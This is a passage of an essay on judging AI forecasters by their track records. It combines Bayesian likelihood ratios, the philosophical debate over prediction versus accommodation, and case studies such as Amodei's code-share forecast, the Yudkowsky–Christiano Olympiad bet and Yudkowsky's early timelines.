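The excuse also makes later misses count more against the warner, because someone who thinks the danger is rising should give a higher probability each time. Suppose a warner gives five successive models a 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing happens. If the warner was right, the chance of that was 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68, or 49%, so the odds favoring the warner over a rival who said zero each time have roughly halved. If a sixth model given a 64% chance also proves harmless, those odds fall to less than a fifth of their original value. It seems right that the early misses should count for very little and the later ones for a lot.

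This only works if the warner states beforehand either a probability for each step or a point by which the danger should have appeared. The writer who searched for false alarms about AI, for example, set a ten-year deadline. If a warner refuses to do either, readers can write down their own probability curve. Alexander recommends that they start with one anyway, so that neither a new warning nor the failure of an old one makes them swing their beliefs too far.

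### Late, or wrong altogether

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), doesn't make clear whose code he meant.

A little over seven months later, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, checked the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, charitably assuming that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The miss worried Redwood less than what Amodei had said in an interview in the meantime. He had said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic,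 then, when the interviewer pressed him, that it was true "on many teams".

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from single digits in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, eighteen months after the forecast, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, which is roughly the job Amodei had said would be left for them.

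The figures depend heavily on what one counts. Montoro points out that Anthropic never defines a contribution, which could be a line of code or a whole set of changes. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who works on Claude's coding tools, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026. Four months later, the company's own figure for merged code was "over 80%".

Anthropic also doesn't represent the whole industry, since it is probably the company most likely to let Claude write its code. *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, from Utrecht University, reports that AI was helping to write nearly 30% of code in the United States shortly before the forecast. In the second quarter of 2026, developers at more than 400 companies put the AI-written share at 51.9% on average, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*.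 Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that in October AI agents were starting 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is kept. These are three different measures, so they don't form a trend, but none of them is close to 90%. If Amodei was talking about everyone's code, his forecast had still not come true more than a year and a half later.

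If he was talking about Anthropic, he predicted the right kind of thing but got the timing wrong. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong in both timing and kind. He was too early about the scans and, at least so far, wrong about what would happen to the jobs.

How much a late arrival should count against a forecaster depends on the rivals again. Suppose three people had each said when AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code, with these (invented) probabilities:

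| | Within 6 months | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 65% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Moderate | 15% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Doubter | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |

After six months the event hasn't happened. The enthusiast gave that outcome a 35% chance, the moderate 85% and the doubter 95%, so the enthusiast trails both by a factor of more than 2. The event then happens in month 18. The enthusiast gave that period a 10% chance, which is a third of what the moderate gave it but twice what the doubter did. Someone who graded the three only at six months would think the doubter had won, when the doubter ends up last.

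A miss about timing should mainly lower trust in a forecaster's dates. When Redwood wrote, Anthropic was predicting extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and a reader who has seen the code forecast slip has some reason to expect this one to slip too. It is hard to say how far. Redwood took Amodei's best guess to have been about four and a half months, so eighteen months is four times as long, but it would be rash to multiply all his timelines by four because of one case. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A two-year error hardly matters in a forecast about 2050, but it is four times the length of a six-month forecast.

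A miss on timing weakens the claim that a misaligned AI will arrive by 2030, but not the argument that such an AI would be dangerous, because that argument doesn't include a date.

Anyone whose prediction fails can say they were merely early, so it helps to check whether the predicted outcome is getting closer. At Anthropic, the share rose from single digits to about 50%, then past 80% and 90%. If it had stayed at 10% for eighteen months, calling the prediction merely early would have been too generous.

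### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Events can also separate two forecasters much less than people think. In November 2021, Yudkowsky argued about the pace of AI with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected smoother progress. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and chose whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded their probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He started at 4% and moved to 8% after looking through some old problems. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

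In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reported that it worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

Yudkowsky won, and the likelihood ratio in his favour is 16% / 8% = 2. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, and one who had trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much. Forecasters often call a factor of 2 one *bit* of evidence. It would take seven independent results like this one, all in the same direction, to get from even odds to better than 100 to 1. Both men missed, as did the forecasters in tournaments, since all of them had said that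 a gold medal probably wouldn't happen. One commenter under the post gave 30%, explaining that it was "just an intuition", and by the same arithmetic beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

 

Even doubling a forecaster's weight because a rival missed once may be too much. Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky's weight should double if an AI won gold at the Olympiad. He moved this to a footnote after another commenter called the update far too strong and suggested a factor of something like 1.05. Neither man had studied the Olympiad carefully. The bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with less of Yudkowsky's, whereas readers mostly want to know which of them understands AI better in general.

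It was also a poor question for telling their views apart. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92% / 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and both men thought that outcome more likely. Estimates of 33% and 67% would have given a factor of 2 whatever happened. Christiano wanted a question like that, but they couldn't find one.

The result mattered more as evidence about AI than about the forecasters. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden take-off from 30% to 50%. Someone who shared his reasoning could revise their probabilities the same way without deciding whether to trust Yudkowsky more.

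### Forecasts without numbers

Most forecasts in a record don't come with a probability, so the reader has to estimate one. Redwood's treatment of Amodei is a good model. Amodei gave a range of three to six months, so Redwood put his best guess in the middle and read him as about 65% confident that the event would happen within six months. Redwood concluded that he had lost a little over one bit to its own view. The formula gives this result if Redwood would have put the probability at about 20%, since 0.8 / 0.35 is 2.3, which is about 1.2 bits.

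Another reader might take "I think we'll be there" to mean anything from 55% to 90%. Against the same 20% rival, the miss would then favor the rival by a factor of between 1.8 and 8. Using that whole range is better than picking the end that suits one's argument. The forecast was too vague to judge the forecaster by if the two ends of the range lead to different verdicts.

The forecaster's exact words can narrow the range. Hinton called his forecast about radiologists "completely obvious", so he can't reasonably claim to have meant 60%. Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, and Redwood notes that people often misquote this as a firm expectation. In the same conversation he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within a few years, but a critic shouldn't apply that number to the forecast about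 code.

A reader has to use the same scale for hits and misses, which pundits on every side tend to forget. If "might" means 10% when the predicted event doesn't happen, it also means 10% when it does, so someone who said that AI might do something deserves only modest credit if it happens.

### When nobody is left to keep score

Every forecast of human extinction that anyone can look up has either failed or not yet reached its date, and this would be true even if the forecasters had been excellent.

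Suppose that in one history humanity faced three dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that in another the dangers were imaginary. Survival has a probability of 1/8 in the first and 1 in the second, so it would favour the second by 8 to 1 if we could have observed either outcome. But only survivors can ask which history is theirs. If we take our survival as given, its probability is 1 in both histories and the ratio is 1, so surviving is no evidence of how dangerous the past was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the name *anthropic shadow* to the way such selection can hide past risks from survivors.

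The main reply comes from a story by the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner stands before a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. He should suspect that they missed on purpose, since his survival was very unlikely if they were trying to kill him and very likely if they weren't. His survival is evidence even though he wouldn't be there to think about it if they had hit him.

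Philosophers still disagree about cases in which the catastrophe would have prevented the observers from ever existing, such as an asteroid impact before humans evolved. Forecasts about AI are easier to assess, because the people judging them were mostly alive when the forecasts were made and so are in the prisoner's position. Their survival is ordinary evidence, and the ratio of 8 to 1 still applies.

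How much a miss counts against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. If humanity is still here when Hubinger's ten years are up, a forecast of zero risk will have given that outcome only about 1.1 times the probability that a forecast of 10% did, but 100 times the probability that a forecast of 99% did. If a thousand people all said that the world would end in the same year, its survival discredits all of them, but it is still a single observation about how dangerous that year was.

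Disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem, so one can test people who expect extinction on any smaller disasters they expect first. This works better for Christiano's view, in which gradual change should produce plenty of warning signs to forecast, than for Yudkowsky's, in which the world could look fairly normal until shortly before extinction.

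## Separating predictions from explanations fitted afterwards

When a forecast fails, the forecaster usually has an explanation. Hinton, for example, now says that radiologists kept their jobs partly because cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans. That may well be true, but he worked it out after he knew the outcome, and it isn't obvious how much credit he should get for it. Philosophers of science have argued about the general question since the 1840s.

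Barnes starts *The Paradox of Predictivism* with someone who has inherited a small fortune and has to choose between two financial advisers. Each adviser has a theory that accounts for all the changes in the prices of certain investments over the past five years. One proposed his theory before the five years began, and the other proposed hers after they ended. Most people would rather hire the one who went first, but it is hard to say why the date should matter when both theories fit the same prices.

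Philosophers would say that he *predicted* the prices and she *accommodated* them, meaning that she used them to build the theory that fits them. *Predictivism* is the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more than accommodated evidence does.

### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

In 1749 David Hartley claimed that a subtle fluid in the brain and nerves transmits vibrations, and he used it to explain sleep, memory, taste, paralysis and sexual desire. He thought that explaining so many things was evidence that the fluid existed. His critics replied that, with enough adjustment, Descartes's physics and Ptolemy's astronomy could explain all the known facts too.

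Seventy years later Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize at the French Academy. One of the judges, Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd. Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The usual account is that this did a lot to convert physicists to the wave theory, though Barnes notes that historians have questioned that account.

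William Whewell concluded from successes of this kind that we can be certain a theory is true if it correctly predicts facts unlike those its author had in mind. He thought no accident could produce such a coincidence. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", but that it was strange for scientists to give them much weight.

Mill didn't explain why successful predictions impressed so many scientists, but John Maynard Keynes did. In a 1921 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes, he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it, whereas people who fit one to the data may have none. The early hypothesis therefore often has more support, but all of the extra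 support comes from that other reason, so coming first adds nothing if the hypothesis was only a guess.

Colin Howson later put the point in terms of probability. Suppose two rival theories each start at 30%. The first implies a particular result. The second contains an adjustable number with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. When the result appears, the first theory keeps its 30%, while the second keeps only the 3% that belonged to the right value. The first theory is now ten times as probable as the second, regardless of when either was proposed.

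### What counts as new

Most philosophers now prefer to define prediction by *use-novelty*, which requires only that the theorist did not use the fact in building the theory. They at first required *temporal novelty*, meaning that nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared. That standard excludes what physicists count as one of the great successes of Einstein's general relativity. The theory accounts for why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, which astronomers had known for decades.

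Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out a drawback of this change, which is that it is much harder to find out what a theorist had in mind than to check a date. For public forecasts, the date is usually the better test, since nobody can have used an outcome that hadn't happened yet.

Barnes has another proposal, which suits forecasting records rather well. He thinks it doesn't matter how someone came up with a theory, only what they relied on when they endorsed it. Prediction then comes in degrees. The higher the probability someone gives a theory without relying on a particular fact, the more strongly they have predicted that fact. A writer who described a scenario in 2015 without saying it was likely hasn't predicted much, however closely events later followed it.

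Philosophers also disagree about why prediction would be better. *Strong predictivists* think it is better in itself. They usually argue that if a theorist designed a theory to fit some facts, the design explains the fit, but otherwise only the theory's truth can explain it. Few people still accept this argument, because a theory can be both true and designed to fit the facts. *Weak predictivists* think a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible. Once you can check for that directly, you no longer need to know whether the facts were predicted.

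### Howson's urn

A few philosophers have gone much further and denied that a theory gets any support from the data its author used to build it. Ronald Giere argued that such data "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". If he were right, nobody could improve a theory by learning from a failed prediction, because the revised theory would get no support from fitting the result that prompted the revision.

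Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose you draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and get black 620 times. You then propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. You built this hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. Howson also answered Giere by arguing that the hypothesis has definite content, and that if this content were false, the draws would probably have been different.

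The urn example works because you already have good reason to trust the method. Each draw has the same chance of being black, and that chance is the only unknown. John Worrall developed this into a general account, in which data used to set an unknown value in a theory give little reason to believe the rest of the theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark fringes it makes. The fringes then support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only if light is a wave, which physicists need other evidence to establish.

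In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) adds that Giere's view has absurd results. Suppose a theory correctly predicts a hundred facts, and its author then modifies it to fit one more while keeping the other hundred. The author has designed the new theory to fit all 101 facts, so on Giere's view none of them supports it, even though it is plainly better than the old one.

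### Maher's coin

The best-known argument for weak predictivism comes from Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). An experimenter tosses a normal-looking coin 99 times in front of Alice (names added), and the results look random. She is then asked for the results of the first 100 tosses, so she lists the 99 she saw and predicts heads for the next. Bob has to predict all 100 results before the first toss. His first 99 predictions are correct, and his prediction for the last toss is heads.

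Alice and Bob now have the same hypothesis and the same 99 tosses in its favour. But the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in Alice's case and close to 1 in Bob's.

Bayes' rule shows why they were right. Suppose you initially gave Bob and Alice each one chance in a billion of being able to foresee the tosses, perhaps by having rigged the coin. Bob is certain to get all 99 right if he can foresee them, but the probability is (1/2)^99, or less than 2 in 10^30, if he is guessing. After 99 hits, the odds that he can foresee the tosses are about 600 billion billion to 1. Alice would have got her 99 right whether or not she could foresee anything, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her chance of having that ability is still one in a billion.

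This is an argument from track record. Bob's 99 hits are evidence that he probably has a reliable method, and that method is the reason to believe his last forecast. The hits provide very little direct evidence about the coin's next toss.

Real forecasters are never as good as Bob, so suppose instead that a reliable forecaster gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a guesser gets 50%, and the starting odds that someone is reliable are 1 to 9. Each hit multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each miss multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

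| Record | Chance of being reliable | Chance that the next forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five hits out of five | 68% | 77% |
| Four out of five | 19% | 58% |
| Three out of five | 3% | 51% |
| Saw the five answers first | 10% | 54% |

It takes nearly three hits to offset one miss, because the example assumes that reliable forecasters rarely miss. If they got only 70% right, a miss would lower the odds much less, multiplying them by 0.6.

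The starting odds also matter a lot, and they depend on how you heard of the forecaster. If only one person in a thousand is reliable, then among a thousand people who each answer five questions, about 31 guessers will get them all right, along with perhaps one reliable forecaster. Someone you hear of only because of a perfect score then has about a 2% chance of being reliable. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) makes a similar objection to treating successful predictions as proof of a scientific theory. Many scientists have tried many theories over a long time, so some striking successes were likely even if those theories were false.

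Maher's real-life example is Dmitri Mendeleyev, who arranged the 62 known elements by weight in his table of 1871 and found gaps in the pattern. He predicted that undiscovered elements would fill three of the gaps and described their properties in detail. Most chemists were sceptical. When John Newlands had presented a similar scheme a few years earlier, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. Then other chemists discovered gallium and scandium, which matched two of Mendeleyev's descriptions, and confidence in his third prediction rose sharply. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third element. Two more elements hardly added to the evidence for a pattern in the first 62, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleyev had predicted them, which suggested that looking for patterns was a good method.

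Historians dispute whether scientists give a theory extra credit for predicting a fact before anyone knew it. Stephen Brush examined several famous cases, including the bending of starlight and the big bang, and found that scientists gave none. He made an exception for Mendeleyev's periodic table, but Eric Scerri and Worrall reject that exception too.

Maher also says that his argument works only if you are unsure how reliable the method is. If you already know whether Bob is guessing, his 99 correct predictions don't change how much you should trust his next one. Marc Lange found another limit by imagining that the tosses alternate, starting with tails, and that Alice and Bob both say the 100th will be heads. Alice now seems just as credible as Bob, because anyone can see the pattern. Bob's success was impressive in the original case because it suggested a pattern that nobody else could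 see. Here too, a record matters most to readers who can't judge the reasoning for themselves.

### Overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a different reason to be wary of explanations fitted afterwards. Measurements contain errors, and a theory that fits them too closely also fits the errors.

Suppose that y is really twice x, and that you measure y at five points with an error of 1 each time:

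| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Measured y | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The best straight line misses each of the five measurements by about 1, while a curve with enough bends (a polynomial of degree four) passes through all of them exactly. That perfect fit was a sign that the curve would predict new values poorly. When x is 6, the true value is 12, and the line predicts 12.2 while the curve predicts 43.

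Hitchcock and Sober measure the trade-off with a formula that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters.

The line has two adjustable parameters and the curve has five. To offset its three extra parameters, the curve would have to make the measurements about 20 times as probable as the line does. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the curve makes the measurements only about 11 times as probable, so the line scores better.

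They then imagine two modellers. One fits a model to the first part of some data and correctly predicts the rest, while the other fits a model to all of it. If both end up with the same model, it makes no difference how they got there. A reader who can see two different models should compare their scores and ignore their history, which matters only to a reader who can't see the models. If that reader knows that both modellers drew curves through every point they had, the predictor is the safer choice, because she can't have overfitted data she hadn't seen. She is also the safer choice if the reader doesn't know how either of them worked, because her success is some evidence that she didn't overfit. But if the reader knows that both used Akaike's formula, the modeller who fitted everything is the better choice, because he had more data.

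So on this account, fitting a theory to known facts is bad practice only when nothing guards against overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober do not say how common that is in science. In public commentary about AI it is surely very common, since hardly anyone who explains last year's events in an essay counts adjustable parameters. (People who fit curves to AI progress can count them, though not all do.)

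Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, disputes Hitchcock and Sober's claim that successful prediction is evidence against overfitting. The claim depends on two inequalities between likelihoods, and Lee sees no good reason to believe the second. Lee also finds that their argument has a consequence that favours accommodation. Even if Hitchcock and Sober are right in general, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the prediction was. An overfitted curve can do quite well on new points close to the old ones, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that next month will resemble this month has given little evidence against overfitting.

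Some machine learning models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only if you expect simpler models to predict better. Akaike's formula is therefore a useful guide to ordinary curve fitting, but it doesn't hold for every kind of model.

Searching through a lot of data can also turn up matches that are due to chance. Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. If you test 200 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant by chance. Someone who searches twenty years of a commentator's columns for one that anticipated ChatGPT runs much the same risk.

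### In defence of fitting afterwards

Dellsén argues that accommodation has its own advantage, because it gives scientists little reason to fake the data. A scientist who has already announced a theory may want the results to agree with it, but one who starts with the results can design a theory to fit them.

Dellsén's examples are mostly about people who knew what they wanted to find. Andrew Wakefield, who claimed that a vaccine caused autism, reported that eight of twelve children had shown symptoms within days of getting it, when only one had. Some people also deceive themselves. After René Blondlot announced the discovery of a new kind of radiation in 1903, more than 40 French scientists said they had seen its effects, though it did not exist. Gregor Mendel's theory implied three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought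 most of Mendel's data were too good to be true, and guessed that an assistant had falsified them.

If you aren't sure that the data D are accurate, your probability for the hypothesis H should be a weighted average:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose a hypothesis is 80% likely to be true if the data are accurate and 30% likely if they aren't. If you are 95% sure that data the hypothesis was built to explain are accurate, but only 85% sure of data it predicted, the hypothesis is 77.5% likely in the first case and 72.5% likely in the second. These numbers are invented and probably exaggerate the difference, since only about 2% of scientists in surveys admit to fabricating or altering data, though 14% say they know of colleagues who have.

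A prediction's advantage over an explanation fitted afterwards disappears if the forecaster gathered the data, and shrinks if other people can easily check the data. Most AI forecasters don't produce the data used to judge their forecasts. For example, OpenAI, not Yudkowsky, ran the model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the figures used to judge Amodei's forecast about code come from his own company, so an outside count would be better evidence, even if nobody suspects fraud.

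Dellsén thinks that prediction and accommodation each have some advantage in most cases, and that there is no obvious way to tell which is larger, so he does not conclude that accommodation is better overall. Syrjänen is more critical of prediction. He accepts that overfitting and similar mistakes are real, but he thinks that prediction has its own problems and that its remaining advantage is small enough that fitting the theory to more data can often outweigh it. He would rather judge a theory by what it implies, such as how specific and wide-ranging its true consequences are, than by what its author knew at the time.

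That seems right for anyone who can examine the theory. But most people deciding whether to trust an AI forecaster can't tell whether an explanation is overfitted, and they don't know how many others the forecaster tried and dropped. For them, a dated forecast that came true is still better evidence than an equally neat explanation offered afterwards.

### What a failed prediction shows

Philosophers in this debate have written mostly about successes, so we have to infer what their views imply about misses. These implications differ quite a lot.

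If Keynes was right that evidence supports a theory equally whether it was known before or after the theory was proposed, the same should hold for evidence against a theory. A false forecast then counts no more against a theory than a conflict with a fact everybody already knew. It also follows that if two people hold the same theory of how AI will develop, and only one publishes the false forecast it implies, the miss counts equally against both their views.

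Maher's account makes the person matter. A miss is evidence that the forecaster's method is unreliable, so it lowers trust in other forecasts from the same method. But someone who only explains things afterwards has no record at all, which isn't the same as a good one. In the example with five questions, a forecaster with four hits and a miss had a 19% chance of being reliable, compared with 10% for someone who saw the answers first. Critics who have never made a forecast sometimes treat one miss by somebody else as proof of their own better judgement, and this arithmetic gives them no support. (With two misses out of five, they would have a point.)

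On Hitchcock and Sober's account, a miss suggests that the forecaster overfitted the earlier data. The remedy is to fit a new model to all the data, including the miss, with a penalty for complexity. The new model should usually predict better than the old one, so a forecaster who makes this revision deserves more trust than one who keeps the old model, and the revision shouldn't count against them.

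Worrall's account applies to missed deadlines. Suppose someone expected a technology by 2025 and now expects it by 2029. The miss helped set the new date in their theory. If there is separate evidence that the technology is coming, 2029 may be a sensible estimate. But the miss is not itself evidence that it is coming, so a forecaster who offers only a new date gives readers no new reason to believe the rest of the theory.

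Dellsén's argument implies that a forecaster's report of their own miss is especially good data, because people rarely invent evidence against themselves. Critics have a motive to make forecasters look wrong, so their quotations, such as those of Hinton's forecast about radiologists, are worth checking.

### Repairing a theory after a miss

People seldom abandon a theory because of one failure, and often they shouldn't. Usually they change part of it to fit what happened. Philosophers call the change *ad hoc* if it does nothing except rescue the theory.

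In an example from Barnes, someone who believes that all bread is nourishing learns that the bread from one region of France is poisonous, and decides that all bread is nourishing except the bread from that region. The new theory fits every known fact, but nobody would admire it. Eighteenth-century chemists who thought that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston had to explain why some materials gain weight when they burn. Some suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, which even some believers in phlogiston found hard to accept.

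Karl Popper objected to such changes because nobody could test them independently. Elie Zahar later distinguished three faults that a change made to rescue a theory might have, and it can have one without the others. It might imply nothing new, imply something new that nobody has confirmed, or fit badly with the ideas behind the original theory. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino, a particle that experimenters might one day detect, to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. Some people thought the proposal was ad hoc, but experimenters detected the neutrino in 1956.

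A forecaster can also dispute the result instead of changing the theory. During the eclipse of 1919, astronomers tested Einstein's prediction about starlight. Two sets of results agreed with it and a third did not. They threw out the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision, though it sounds like the sort of excuse Popper warned against, because the astronomers had evidence about the mirror that did not depend on whether Einstein was right. In the same way, forecasters who say a question was badly worded, or that the judges graded it wrongly, should be able to show this to someone who doesn't share their theory.

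Imre Lakatos turned these ideas into a test that applies over time. He thought scientists work in *research programmes*. Each has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong, which is normal. The programme is making progress if each new version predicts something new and unexpected, and doing still better if some of those predictions come true. It is in trouble if the new versions only explain what has already happened. Lakatos also compared programmes with their rivals, so one bad year isn't decisive.

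Hinton's explanation of his miss can be tested. His core claim is that AI will come to read scans better than people do, but he has changed his assumptions about how this will affect jobs. If cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans, the number of scans should have grown fastest where AI cut the cost of reading most. Researchers could check this by comparing, say, mammograms with brain scans. Finding that pattern would be some independent evidence for the explanation. If scans of every kind grew at the same rate, the explanation begins to look like one fitted afterwards. Revised arguments about AI risk can be tested in the same way.

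Until there are results, a reader can still estimate how much a miss should lower the probability of a theory that needs an excuse, by asking how likely the excuse would have seemed beforehand. Suppose you gave a theory 40% and its rival 60%. The theory implied that an event would happen unless a certain excuse applied, the rival implied that it wouldn't happen, and it didn't. If the excuse had seemed 50% likely before the miss, the theory keeps half of its 40%, and its probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If the excuse had seemed only 2% likely, the probability falls to about 1%. This is Howson's reasoning about adjustable theories, and it explains why "the regulators were slow" can be a decent excuse while negative weight was a terrible one.

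It is hard to judge excuses for a failed forecast fairly after the event, because almost any excuse sounds more plausible once you know that something went wrong. Forecasters can list in advance what would make their forecast fail even if their theory were true. When they revise a theory, they can also name something that the new version implies and the old one did not, with a probability and a date. Physicists took 26 years to detect the neutrino that Pauli had proposed, but a revised theory of AI will usually imply something that people can check within a year or two.

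## Judging a forecast that rests on an argument

When a forecast that rests on an argument fails, at least one of the argument's premises was probably false. A reader can list the premises, work out which one failed, and check whether the same person's current argument still uses it. If it does, the miss undermines the current argument. If it doesn't, the miss may still reflect badly on the person's judgement, but the argument is about as strong as it was before.

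LeCun's claim that autoregressive models are doomed is easy to judge because its premises are explicit. The premise that failed was that a model can't recover from its own errors. His current argument for a new approach to AI doesn't depend on that premise, so the failed forecast leaves that argument about as credible as before.

Often nobody can tell which premise failed. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of each premise, and the least likely premise falls the most. Suppose a forecast needed three independent premises, A, B and C, which a reader considered 90%, 80% and 50% likely. The chance that all three hold is 36%. If the forecast fails, A drops to 84%, B to 69% and C to 22%. A current argument that uses only A has lost very little support, while one that uses C has lost most of it. The starting percentages should be the ones people gave before the forecast failed, because afterwards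 supporters of the current argument will blame a premise they have already given up, and opponents will blame one that it still uses.

Several misses can also come from one premise, and then they count nearly as one. Suppose a sound thinker's premises are true 80% of the time and an unsound thinker's only 40%. Suppose also that a forecast drawn from a true premise fails 10% of the time and one drawn from a false premise always fails. A single miss then multiplies the odds that the thinker is unsound by 0.64 / 0.28, or about 2.3. Three misses from three separate premises multiply the odds by about 12, but three from the same premise multiply them by only about 3. Hits work the same way. Ten correct forecasts drawn from one good idea are evidence of only one good idea, which may not help with the next question.

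Many arguments about AI risk are conditional. They claim that if AI reaches a certain level, it will be dangerous, so that

P(catastrophe) = P(AI reaches the level) × P(catastrophe | AI reaches the level).

A forecaster might give an 80% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will be built in a given decade, and a 50% chance that it will cause one if built. Together these imply a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the decade ends without such an AI, the 80% looks too high, but the miss is usually not evidence about the 50%. It could be if the delay gave researchers time to make AI safer, or if both numbers rested on the same premise. The 50% also remains untested until such an AI exists, so the forecaster can't count the lack of a refutation as support for it.

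### Yudkowsky's misses

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes six complaints, two of them about forecasts that Garfinkel considers fairly clear misses. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky argued that engineers would probably develop nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom "no later than 2010", and that someone would almost certainly misuse it on a scale that could destroy the planet. He wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. According to Garfinkel, this was a large part of the case for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which originally planned to build such an AI itself.

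The claim about misuse is conditional, and nobody has tested it. The premise that failed was about speed. Yudkowsky pointed out that machines could already make any DNA sequence, and so any protein. He thought only the design was missing, and that 100K of information from the future would be enough to specify a protein that led to nanotechnology overnight.

The other clear miss is about AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute designed a programming language called Flare for the project and promised that it would handle problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 he was still looking for programmers. He wrote that his latest theory of intelligence might let the project need fewer people, provided they were brilliant.

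Garfinkel treats Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson as more disputable, since nobody has yet seen how a take-off goes. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". The forecast sometimes attributed to him, that economic output would rise by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, uses a figure that came from Hanson. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million, and then nanotechnology and more growth. Garfinkel gives this reply in a footnote and says his point stands even if the number of orders of magnitude is halved, which is fair, because the forecast would still be extraordinary.

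Besides citing the size of the genome and the gap between humans and chimpanzees, Yudkowsky argued that the brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer's operating system, and that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. Garfinkel accepts that ten million lines of code might be enough, in principle, to train a system that can do anything a given person can do. But all of this could be true and computing power could still be the main obstacle to building such a system. The mistake was the unstated assumption that if the design is short, hardware and data hardly matter. The AI systems of the past fifteen years have needed enormous amounts of both.

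The three forecasts seem to share the premise that a few clever people could transform the world just by finding a small amount of the right information. If so, the three misses count as little more than one, and a reader who rejects the premise has already made most of the correction they warrant.

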